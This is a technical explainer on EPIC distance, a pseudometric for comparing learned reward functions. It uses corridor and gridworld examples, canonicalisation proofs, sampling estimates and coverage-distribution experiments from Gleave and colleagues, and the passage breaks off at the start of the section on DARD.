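# EPIC distance as a measure of agreement between learned reward functions and human labels

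## Why compare reward functions directly instead of training a policy on them?

EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far apart two reward functions are. A reward function specifies the task in a reinforcement-learning system by giving a number to each thing the system might do, and training shifts the system's behaviour towards whatever earns high numbers. When people cannot write a reward function by hand, an algorithm can learn one from human data, but somebody then has to check whether it matches what people wanted. Researchers usually did this indirectly, by training a system on the learned reward and watching how it behaved. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed using EPIC instead.

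### The vocabulary, with a small robot

Suppose a robot waits in a corridor with three charging stations, A, B and C. Its owner prefers it to be at A, then B, then C, and last in the corridor. The robot's location is the *state*. On each step the robot takes an *action*, either driving to a station or staying put. Each step is a *transition*, made up of the state, the action and the next state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each transition. Say the owner's reward is 3 for a step that ends at A, 2 at B, 1 at C and 0 in the corridor.

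A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness in it. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards counting for less:

return = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives to A and stays there forever earns 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30. Staying at B earns 20 and staying at C earns 10. A policy is *optimal* for a reward if no other policy has a higher expected return, so the optimal policy here is to go to A and stay.

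The *reference reward* is the reward used to judge a policy. It can be a known true reward, a hand-written one or a set of human judgements. *Regret* is how much return, measured by the reference reward, is lost by following a policy chosen using a different reward. If a badly learned reward leads the robot to B, the regret is 30 − 20 = 10.

### Where learned rewards come from

The reward for the corridor is easy to write, but many tasks are much harder to specify as a function of a robot's sensors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

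One way around this is to learn from demonstrations. A person does the task, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified the main problem with this approach, which they called degeneracy. A large set of reward functions fits the same observed policy. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since every policy is optimal for it.

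Otherwise, people supply labels, the simplest of which marks a single state as goal or not goal. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, collected labels of this kind for a simulated humanoid robot with tasks such as kneeling or doing the splits. Written as 1 and 0, goal labels amount to a reward function, but a poor one to train on. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the robot gets no signal until it reaches the goal.

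A score places one item on a scale, say from 1 to 10. Turning scores into a reward is ordinary regression. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) fit the reward so that its sum over a stretch of behaviour comes close to the score. The weak point of scores is that annotators can use the scale differently. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had annotators draw a curve between 0 and 1 under a video of a robot arm to show how far along the task was at each moment. The annotators agreed well on which moments in a video were better than others but often used the scale differently overall, so Cabi and colleagues trained their reward on the order of moments within a video rather than on the raw values.

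A pairwise preference ranks two items without scoring either. Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two clips, each one or two seconds long, they preferred, then trained a reward function to predict the answers. The probability that a person picks the first clip is usually assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first clip's total reward minus the second's. Because only this difference matters, the data don't determine the reward's overall level, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean zero and a fixed spread. Rewards for language models are even less constrained. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, even a different amount for each prompt, doesn't change any predicted preference.

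Direct comparisons can capture preferences that scores miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale and also compare the answers in each pair directly. Across the dataset, the gap in scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But when both answers had the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Preferences that Wang and colleagues derived from the scores also made comparatively weak training data in their early experiments.

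Each kind of label is noisy in its own way. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on judging generated video, reports that preferences can be noisy when labellers must choose between near-equals, and scores when items are borderline. Yes-or-no checklists reach agreement of around 89%, but the rewards they give are coarse. Scores are also scarcer than preferences because they take more labour and need precise rubrics, according to *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025). They are still used, however. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes training image reward models on both human scores and human preferences, and keeping the scores.

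### The rollout method and its faults

The standard test of a learned reward function, however it was learned, is to train a policy on it, run the policy, and examine what it does. Gleave and colleagues call this the *rollout method*. If a reference reward exists, researchers can use it to compute the policy's return; otherwise, people have to watch the policy's behaviour. The method is appealing because good behaviour is the ultimate goal, but Gleave and colleagues make three criticisms of it.

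The first reason is that comparing reward functions directly can take much less time and labour than training a policy on each one. On their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues timed the comparison on a simple control task. The rollout method took just over four hours, while a quick EPIC estimate took 17 seconds and a far more precise one took nearly two hours. Training language models requires much more compute. Most of the training runs in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used 32 high-end Nvidia GPUs for about 48 hours each, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours to try one reward on one policy. Having people judge the resulting behaviour adds more work. Rocamonde and colleagues had a rater go through 100 trajectories per task, and they used labelled states partly because repeating this for every variant of a reward would have been too expensive.

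Trial runs are also dangerous in some domains, such as insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) study both, among others, in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They judge a learned reward by checking whether it ranks 500 recorded trajectories in the same order as the true reward does.

The rollout method can also produce false negatives. The learned reward may be exactly right, but if the training algorithm fails to find a good policy for it, a researcher who sees only the bad behaviour may blame the reward. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks a policy trained on human preferences scored higher on the true reward than a policy trained on the true reward itself, possibly because the learned reward gave more helpful guidance along the way. Applied strictly, the rollout method would rank the true reward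 below the learned one on those tasks.

Something similar happens with language models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve a policy when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. This evidence is a little weaker, because a high benchmark score does not prove that a reward is good, but it shows how much the outcome can depend on the training set-up.

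Testing a learned reward by training a policy on it can produce false positives, where a wrong reward passes the test. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B to C and an agent that learns the order A, C, B. In the corridor, that means a learned reward of 3 at A, 2 at C and 1 at B. The robot drives to A and stays there, earning 30 by the owner's reward. Its regret is zero, and no number of further rollouts in that corridor would reveal the error. If someone then parks a trolley in front of A, the robot drives to C, the owner's least favourite station, and earns 10 when it could have earned 20 at B.

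Gleave and colleagues also give a less contrived example. Two of their reward functions for a three-by-three grid, Path and Cliff, share an optimal policy when every move succeeds. If moves sometimes slip in the wrong direction, the best policy for Cliff becomes a detour along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling into a "cliff" worth −4. Rollouts on the non-slippery grid don't reveal this difference, but the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27. Better behaviour also didn't indicate a closer reward match in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), where automated search over rewards improved the trained policies without bringing the rewards closer to the reference.

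False positives matter to the extent that the robot is used, or might later be used, somewhere different from where it was tested. An owner who will only ever run it in this corridor, with A always free, loses nothing from the swap. Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting EPIC alongside policy-based results.

### Why subtracting one reward from the other fails

Averaging the absolute difference between two reward functions over transitions is the obvious way to compare them directly, but it fails because a reward's units are arbitrary. Multiplying the owner's reward by ten makes every return ten times larger and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with a rival family of distances, describes the problem in general form. A reward and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart even though they rank all policies the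 same way. If a reward is scaled down enough, it can also be arbitrarily close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

The corridor shows both. Counting each of the four places where a step can end once:

| Pair of rewards | Average difference | Pearson correlation | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's reward; the same times 10 | 13.5 | 1 | Always the same |
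| Owner's reward; B and C swapped | 0.5 | 0.8 | The same until A closes |
| Owner's reward times 0.01; times −0.01 | 0.03 | −1 | Opposite |

By average difference, the harmless pair looks worst and the pair in total opposition looks best.

*Pearson correlation*, which measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together, gets the order right. It compares how far each reward lies above or below its own average on each transition, and is high if the two deviations tend to have the same sign and similar relative size. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that one list is a positive multiple of the other, possibly plus a constant, and 0 means no linear relation. The calculation subtracts each list's average and divides by its spread, so changing the units or adding a constant to every reward does not affect the result. Ignoring the constant is correct when the process never ends, because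 an extra 5 per step at γ = 0.9 adds 50 to every policy's return and so favours none of them.

The reward in the middle row has a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider good agreement, but it sends the robot to the wrong station as soon as A closes.

Correlation alone would still miss some pairs of equivalent rewards. Gleave and colleagues give two grid rewards, Sparse and Dense, that look quite different but have the same optimal policies, because apart from scale they differ only in *when* the reward arrives. EPIC first removes differences in timing, then computes a distance from the correlation.

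A distance of this type is a *pseudometric*, which means that anything is at distance zero from itself, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). A full metric also requires that only identical things be at distance zero. That rule would be a mistake for rewards, because the owner's reward and ten times the owner's reward are different functions that should count as the same.

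When the reference reward is hard to query, Gleave and colleagues suggest querying it a limited number of times, using the answers to build a stand-in that is easier to query, and comparing every learned reward with the stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the reference and a learned reward is 0.2 from the stand-in, the triangle inequality guarantees that the learned reward is at most 0.3 from the reference. A set of human labels can also serve as a stand-in, but outside benchmarks there is rarely a true reward to query, so the labels' distance from what people actually want is usually unknown and this bound can't be calculated.

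## How is EPIC distance defined, and which differences does it ignore?

EPIC distance ignores potential shaping, which moves reward earlier or later in time, and changes of units. Neither affects which policies are optimal, whatever the environment.

### Which rewards count as the same

Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ *equivalent* if there is a positive number λ and a bounded function Φ of the state such that, for every transition,

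R₂(s, a, s') = λ R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, a is the action, and s' is the state after it. The number λ changes the units of the reward without changing the ranking of policies. The definition allows only positive values because a negative λ would reverse the ranking and λ = 0 would make all policies equally good.

The rest of the formula, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), is *potential shaping*, and Φ is the *potential*. Arriving at s' adds γΦ(s') to the reward. The next step starts from s', so it subtracts Φ(s'), which becomes γΦ(s') after one step of discounting. The two terms cancel exactly.

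In the corridor example with γ = 0.9, suppose station B has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has 0. Shaping raises the reward for driving from the corridor to B from 2 to 2 + 9 = 11, but lowers the reward for each further step at B to 2 + 9 − 10 = 1. Driving to B and staying there therefore earns 11 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 20, the same as without shaping. If the robot stops at B on the way to A, it gets the 11 but loses 10 on leaving, so its return is still 29. Going straight to A still earns 30 and remains the best choice.

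The same cancellation happens along any trajectory. After T steps, only the two ends are left:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the process never ends and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and no policy can influence where it starts. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount. Nothing in this argument depends on how the environment responds to actions, so it holds just as well with a trolley in front of A or with slippery wheels. (Episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps need more care, because γᵀΦ(s_T) then depends on where the policy ends up.)

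*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing the actions within each state. The value of an action is the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. They also proved that it is the only addition to a reward function guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs*. Gleave and colleagues make the stronger statement that, for any other addition, there is some reward and some environment in which the old and new rewards share no optimal policy. This is a good reason for a distance to ignore shaping but count other additions as differences.

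Jenner and colleagues show that knowing part of how the environment works often doesn't loosen the rule. Suppose a designer knows that a robot moves between neighbouring squares of a grid, but not where the walls are or how often moves fail. Potential shaping is still the only safe addition, as long as different actions could lead to different neighbours. If the designer knows the environment exactly, further differences become harmless, but EPIC still counts them.

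Adding a constant c to every reward is a form of shaping when γ is below 1, because a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state gives γΦ − Φ = c. For an extra 5 per step at γ = 0.9, the potential is −50 everywhere. This doesn't work at γ = 1, where a constant potential adds nothing, but there an extra 5 per step would make the return of an endless process infinite anyway.

EPIC distance does not ignore a change to the rewards just because it preserves their order. Squaring the owner's rewards gives 9 at A, 4 at B, 1 at C and 0 in the corridor, so the stations keep their ranking. Suppose the dock at A is faulty, and a robot that tries to be there ends half its steps in the corridor. Trying for A then averages 1.5 per step under the owner's reward, which is worse than B's 2, but 4.5 under the squared reward, which is better than B's 4. The gaps between rewards matter whenever a policy has to trade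 one outcome against the chance of another, and a distance based only on order would miss this.

### Removing the shaping

Every reward function belongs to an infinite family of shaped versions of itself. *Canonicalisation* replaces each member of the family with the same representative, the canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The lowercase letters are the transition being scored. S and S' are independent random draws from one chosen distribution over states, and A is a random draw from a chosen distribution over actions. E is the average over those draws.

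The formula is easier to read with two abbreviations. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step that leaves s, which is E[R(s, A, S')], and let M be the average of m over all states. Then

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

Subtracting m(s) cancels the potential of the state the step leaves, because raising Φ(s) lowers every reward for leaving s, and the average m(s) drops with them. Adding γm(s') cancels the potential of the state the step reaches, and subtracting γM cancels any remaining constant. Canonicalisation is potential shaping with m as the potential, plus a constant, so the canonical form has the same optimal policies as the original reward (for γ below 1). In their slides, Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical form as the shaped and shifted version of R for which the mean reward for leaving any state is zero.

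The proof that shaping makes no difference takes a few lines. Shape R with a potential Φ, and write Φ̄ for the average potential. Then:

- R(s, a, s') changes by γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- m(s) changes by γΦ̄ − Φ(s)
- M changes by γΦ̄ − Φ̄

Putting these into the formula, the canonical form changes by

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[γΦ̄ − Φ(s')] − [γΦ̄ − Φ(s)] − γ[γΦ̄ − Φ̄]

The terms in Φ(s') cancel, as do those in Φ(s). That leaves γ²Φ̄ − γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄, which is zero.

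The last step relies on S and S' having the same distribution, so that both have the average potential Φ̄. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that if the distributions differ, some shaping remains, equal to γ times the difference between the two average potentials. This remainder alone does not change the distance, because it is the same for every transition and correlation ignores added constants. They describe a more serious problem when the rewards of many transitions are unknown, because the averages themselves are then inaccurate.

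The averages also include steps that the environment doesn't allow, such as a jump from one corner of a grid to the other. Gleave and colleagues included these steps so that the canonical form wouldn't depend on the training environment, because a step that is impossible there may be possible where the system is eventually used. But according to Jenner and colleagues, rewards on impossible steps can make the distance unreasonably high. Their canonical form uses only the steps known to be possible. For each family of shaped rewards, it is the member with the smallest weighted sum of squares.

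### From correlation to distance

Two canonical forms can still differ in their units, and the Pearson correlation takes care of that. Gleave and colleagues turn the correlation ρ into a distance with the formula

Pearson distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

| Correlation ρ | Pearson distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −1 | 1 |

The EPIC distance between R₁ and R₂ is the Pearson distance between C(R₁) and C(R₂), taken over transitions from a *coverage distribution*, which the researcher has to choose. In full:

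EPIC(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ(C(R₁)(S, A, S'), C(R₂)(S, A, S')))/2)

In this last formula, S, A and S' are drawn together as a transition from the coverage distribution, so the next state can depend on the state and action. Equivalent rewards are always at distance 0, because the canonical form removes shaping, and multiplying a reward by λ multiplies its canonical form by λ, which doesn't change the correlation.

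The distance changes fastest when the correlation is close to 1. A drop in correlation from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.22 to the distance, while a drop from 0.1 to 0 adds only about 0.04. The corridor reward with B and C swapped has a correlation of 0.8 with the owner's reward, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.32. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.7 rather than 1, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also notes, because only exact opposites have a distance of 1.

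Geometrically, a canonical reward is a vector in a space with one dimension for each transition. Skalse and colleagues prove that the correlation is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, and that the EPIC distance is half the straight-line distance between them once both are scaled to length 1. They add that the coverage distribution must be the same as the distributions used for canonicalisation, because only then does each canonical reward average zero over the transitions being compared. This condition was vague in the original paper.

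EPIC distance is undefined when one of the rewards consists only of shaping. The canonical form of such a reward is zero everywhere, and correlation with a constant is undefined. The simplest example is the all-zero reward, which fits any demonstration.

### A worked example

Consider an environment with two states, 0 and 1, where the action has no bearing on the reward. Entering state 1 earns 1, including by staying there, and entering state 0 earns nothing. Let γ = 0.5 and give all four possible steps equal weight. Now shape this reward with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 2:

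| Step | Original reward | Shaping added | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the shaped column, staying in state 0 and staying in state 1 both give zero reward, so a reader might conclude that staying in state 1 is no better. The raw correlation between the two rewards is 0.707, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.38 and suggests a substantial disagreement.

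Canonicalisation removes the shaping. For the original reward, a step out of either state earns 0.5 on average, so m(0), m(1) and M are all 0.5 and the canonical form is the reward minus 0.5. For the shaped reward, m(0) = 1, m(1) = −1 and M = 0. The step from 0 to 1 then has the canonical value 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5, and the step from 1 to 0 has −2 + 0.5 × 1 + 1 − 0 = −0.5. The remaining two steps work out in the same way, so both rewards have the same canonical form and the EPIC distance is 0.

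A different potential can make the raw comparison much worse. With Φ(1) = −10, the shaped rewards for the four steps are 0, −4, 10 and 6. Their correlation with the original rewards is −0.37, which wrongly suggests that the two reward functions are opposed. The optimal policy is still to get to state 1 and stay there, and the EPIC distance is still 0.

### The gridworld pairs

Gleave and colleagues use rewards for a three-by-three grid to show which differences EPIC distance ignores and which it counts. They calculated the distances exactly, with γ = 0.99 and equal weight on every combination of state and action. The distance between the Sparse and Dense rewards is 0, because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse.

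The EPIC distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 between their canonical forms. The two rewards share an optimal policy when moves never slip, but their distance is above zero because equivalent rewards must have the same optimal policies in *every* environment. Two rewards can therefore have a positive EPIC distance and still lead to identical behaviour in a given environment. The 0.27 also doesn't indicate how slippery the grid must be before Path and Cliff lead to different behaviour, because it summarises how the rewards differ across all the steps and isn't calculated for a particular chance of slipping.

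### What the triangle inequality allows

The Pearson distance needs its square root to satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, if the vectors for three rewards lie in one plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, neighbours correlate at 0.87 and the outer two at 0.5. Without the root, the distances between neighbours would be 0.07 each, and their sum of 0.14 would be less than the outer pair's distance of 0.25, violating the inequality. With the root, the distances between neighbours are 0.26 each, and their sum of 0.52 exceeds the outer pair's distance of 0.5.

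The triangle inequality justifies comparing learned rewards with a stand-in for an expensive reference. It gives both a minimum and a maximum for the distance between a learned reward and the reference. If a learned reward is 0.2 from the stand-in, and the stand-in is 0.1 from the reference, then the learned reward is between 0.1 and 0.3 from the reference. The inequality can therefore rule out a perfect match as well as a terrible one. It applies only if all the distances use the same coverage distribution and the same canonicalisation.

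The guarantee weakens quickly as the distances grow. Suppose a stand-in reward is the sum of two uncorrelated parts, speed and safety, with equal variance. One learned reward captures only speed and another captures only safety. Each has a correlation of 0.71 with the stand-in and a distance of 0.38 from it, which might seem acceptable, but the two learned rewards are uncorrelated with each other.

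Gleave and colleagues also suggest using the distance when there is no reference reward. Researchers can compare rewards learned by different methods or from different data and look for clusters. If every reward in a cluster is within 0.1 of the one at its centre, no two members are more than 0.2 apart. Gleave and colleagues argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, since several methods arrived at a similar answer. That seems reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but rewards learned from the same faulty labels could form a tight cluster and share the same error.

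### Two simpler ideas and why they fail

Since policies maximise return, the obvious alternative is to correlate returns instead of rewards on single steps. Gleave and colleagues call this *episode return correlation* (ERC). It computes each episode's return under both rewards, then applies the Pearson distance to the two lists of returns. ERC quantifies the relationship that earlier researchers had shown in scatter plots of one return against another.

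Shaping can change the ERC distance when episodes start in different states, because it changes each return by −Φ(s₀). In the two-state example, suppose there are four endless episodes. From each starting state, one goes to state 0 and stays there, and one goes to state 1 and stays there. Under the original reward, the returns are 0 and 2 from either starting state. Under the first shaped reward, they are still 0 and 2 from state 0, but −2 and 0 from state 1. The correlation is 0.707 and the distance is 0.38, which is the error canonicalisation was meant to prevent. With a large enough potential, the return depends almost entirely on the starting state, and shaping can push the ERC distance almost to 0 or almost to 1 for any pair of rewards.

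Shaping does not change ERC in endless episodes if the starting state is fixed. In finite episodes, the final state must be fixed too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves more generally that, in endless processes, shaping preserves preferences between distributions of trajectories if and only if those distributions have the same distribution of starting states.

Gleave and colleagues saw the problem in PointMass, a task in which an agent starts at a random position on a line and accelerates left or right to reach the middle. They compared a reward for being close to the middle with a shaped version of it. The ERC distance between these equivalent rewards was 0.56, while the EPIC estimate was below 0.001.

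ERC is quick and easy to implement, and it picked up a similarity that EPIC missed in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC gave a distance of around 0.71 between any reward for running and any reward for backflips, whereas ERC gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel. Gleave and colleagues still advise against relying on ERC alone, because it can mislead badly when rewards include shaping.

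Their other baseline, *nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC), accounts for shaping directly. It searches the rescaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version closest to the other reward, the target, and measures the remaining gap. If it searched versions of both rewards, both could shrink towards zero until the gap vanished. So NPEC keeps the target fixed and divides the gap by the one that the all-zero reward would leave.

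NPEC is not symmetric, and therefore not a pseudometric, because it treats the two rewards differently. Gleave and colleagues give an example with no discounting and two states, neither of which the agent can leave, so shaping has no effect. One reward is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other is 1 in both. The closest rescaling of the first reward to the second is 0 and 1, which leaves an average gap of 0.5. In the other direction, no rescaling of the second reward brings the average gap below 1. NPEC divides each gap by the gap that the all-zero reward leaves, which is 1 in both cases, so the distance is 0.5 one way and 1 the other.

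NPEC is also hard to calculate. In a small grid, it can be computed exactly, and the results broadly resemble EPIC's, though they cluster near 1. For example, the NPEC distances between the Penalty reward and all the others there are between 0.98 and 1, while the EPIC distances range from 0.66 to 1. In larger environments, the best potential has to be approximated with a neural network, and the result may fall short of the best one. NPEC divides one such approximation by another, so the estimate can be too high or too low. It was 0.58 instead of 0 on the equivalent PointMass pair, and on two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, it often exceeded 1, NPEC's theoretical maximum.

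## How is the distance estimated, and how much depends on the transitions sampled?

In a small grid, a program can calculate EPIC distance exactly by going through every transition. A robot arm has infinitely many states, so researchers have to estimate both the canonical form and the correlation from samples.

### The sampling algorithm

Gleave and colleagues use two batches of samples:

1. Draw a first batch of N_V transitions (s, a, s') from the coverage distribution. The correlation will run over this batch.
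2. Draw a second batch of N_M pairs (u, x), each made up of an action and a state. This batch supplies the averages for canonicalisation.
3. For each transition in the first batch, estimate m(s), the average reward for leaving s, as the mean of R(s, u, x) over the second batch. Estimate m(s') in the same way.
4. Calculate R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s). The constant −γM in the full formula can stay out, because correlation ignores constants.
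5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other reward, then take the Pearson distance between the two lists of canonical values.

The amount of computation is proportional to N_V × N_M, because the estimate combines every transition in the first batch with every pair in the second. Collecting both batches takes only N_V + N_M steps in the environment.

Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five rewards on PointMass:

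| Method | Time (seconds) | Environment steps | Reward queries | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, quick | 17 | 8,192 | 17 million | 0.023 |
| EPIC, precise | 6,738 | 65,536 | 1.07 billion | 0.006 |
| Episode return correlation | 1,376 | 6.6 million | 6.6 million | 0.016 |
| Nearest point in equivalence class | 29,769 | 75 million | 75 million | 0.316 |
| Policy training | 14,745 | 75 million | 75 million | – |

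The quick estimate used batches of 4,096 and three repeats, and the precise one used batches of 32,768 and 30 repeats. The policy training time is estimated for three training runs on each of the five rewards, based on a single policy that took 16 minutes and 23 seconds to train.

The quick estimate is accurate enough for most purposes. Compared with policy training, EPIC reduces environment steps far more than reward queries. That is fine for a small reward function, but a billion queries would take a lot of compute with a large neural network, and a human annotator could not answer that many.

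The confidence intervals measure only the noise from drawing a finite sample. They don't reveal whether the coverage distribution was a sensible choice.

### How coverage changes the answer

The coverage distribution determines how much each disagreement between two rewards counts. In the corridor with charging stations A, B and C, the owner's reward and the version with B and C swapped are 0.32 apart if steps end equally often in all four places. A robot that already behaves well might end 49% of its steps at A, 49% in the corridor and 1% each at B and C. With a sample from that robot, the correlation between the same two rewards rises from 0.8 to 0.995 and their distance drops to 0.05. If no step ends at B or C, the distance is 0.

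Narrow sampling also makes the canonical form fragile. Gleave and colleagues prove that if the reward for one transition, from x to x' by action u, is wrong by 1, the shaping that canonicalisation applies changes by at most

(1 + γp(x)) × p(u) × p(x')

where p is the probability of drawing each state or action for the averages. With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, that is about 0.0025. But if one state has a probability of a half, and so does one action, an error on staying in that state by that action can shift the shaping by 0.37.

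Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend sampling a wide range of *plausible* transitions. In most of their experiments, they collected transitions from a policy that acts at random and drew the states and actions for the averages from the same data.

### The PointMaze experiment

To see how much the choice matters for learned rewards, Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards and measured how far each was from the true one:

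- **Regression** fitted the reward directly to the true reward of each transition.
- **Preference comparison** fitted it to judgements of which of two short trajectories was better.
- **Two adversarial methods** learned from 100,000 steps of expert demonstration. They train a reward to tell the expert's behaviour from a policy's, while the policy learns to imitate the expert. One version of the reward depends on the state alone and the other on the state and action.

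All the data were synthetic. The labels came from the true reward and the demonstrations from a policy trained on it, so the experiment does not show how inconsistent human labels would affect the distances.

Gleave and colleagues calculated each distance with three coverage distributions. The first came from a policy taking random actions, the second from the expert policy, and the third from switching between the two policies with a probability of 5% at each step.

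| Learned reward | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Preference comparison | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |

EPIC ranks the rewards in the same order in every column, and each reward's distance varies by less than a factor of two. The two baselines are much less stable. By the nearest-point method, the state-only adversarial reward is 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward is under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage. With episode return correlation, the same ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5.

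EPIC looks less steady when converted back to correlations. For the state-only adversarial reward, the correlation with the true reward is 0.35 under random coverage and 0.67 under the mixture. For the other adversarial reward, it is negative under every coverage, from −0.20 to −0.73. The choice of coverage didn't affect which of these four rewards looked best, but a reader given only one number for a mediocre reward could form quite different impressions of it depending on the coverage used.

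Gleave and colleagues also tried coverage distributions they expected to be bad. In one, called Jail, a random policy stayed inside a tiny square that excluded the goal. The distance for regression rose from about 0.03 to 0.71, and preference comparison, at 0.46, became the best of the four. The true reward probably varies so little inside the square that small errors in a learned reward dominate the correlation. Another distribution came from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal. The paper's figures show the two adversarial rewards swapping places under this distribution too, at 0.71 for state only and 0.67 for state and action, although Gleave and colleagues count only one change of ranking across these tests.

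### Mirage

The errors in the learned PointMaze rewards showed up under any reasonable coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, Mirage, whose error is easy to miss. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the real goal. This state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, and off the expert's route.

Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 under random coverage, lower than that of any learned reward, and 0.00005 under expert coverage. It rose to 0.40 only under the mixture of the two. The distance was large under the mixture because the expert policy often moved the point around the wall and the random policy then made it stray from the goal.

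A policy trained on the reward may often visit states that are rare in the sample. Mirage gives its highest reward in the place the sample misses, so training pushes a policy towards it. Training does reveal this error, since a policy trained on Mirage performs about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward.

The confidence intervals gave some warning. They were within 1% of the mean for the learned rewards, but the interval for Mirage under random coverage ran from 0.0035 to 0.035, presumably because only some samples included a few transitions near the mirage state. Under expert coverage, the upper end for Mirage was still only 0.00009, so a researcher would have seen nothing suspicious.

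Sampling as broadly as possible doesn't solve the problem either. When Gleave and colleagues drew each component of the state independently from a bell curve, Mirage's distance was 0.00006. Most of those transitions were physically impossible, and almost none came near the mirage state. The mixture worked better, but Gleave and colleagues knew where the error was because they had put it there, whereas nobody knows which rare states to include for a real learned reward.

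### Impossible transitions

Canonicalisation has a different coverage problem. Step 3 of the algorithm pairs each state with random states from the whole dataset, so most of the transitions it averages over are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written reward gives a sensible value for this transition, but a learned reward wasn't trained on anything like it, so its output could be almost anything.

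These errors may not average out. If a learned reward gives very inaccurate values for jumps out of a state, the estimate of m(s) for that state is wrong, and the error affects the canonical value of every transition that starts or ends there.

This problem is hard to see in PointMaze. Wulfe and colleagues point out that the true reward there depends only on the current state and the action, so rewards learned from it tend to ignore the next state. An impossible next state therefore does little harm. The same should be true of any reward that depends on a single state, since the individual states are familiar and only their pairing is strange.

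### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which replaces the random pairings with transitions that could nearly all happen. It requires a *transition model*, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. The transformed reward is

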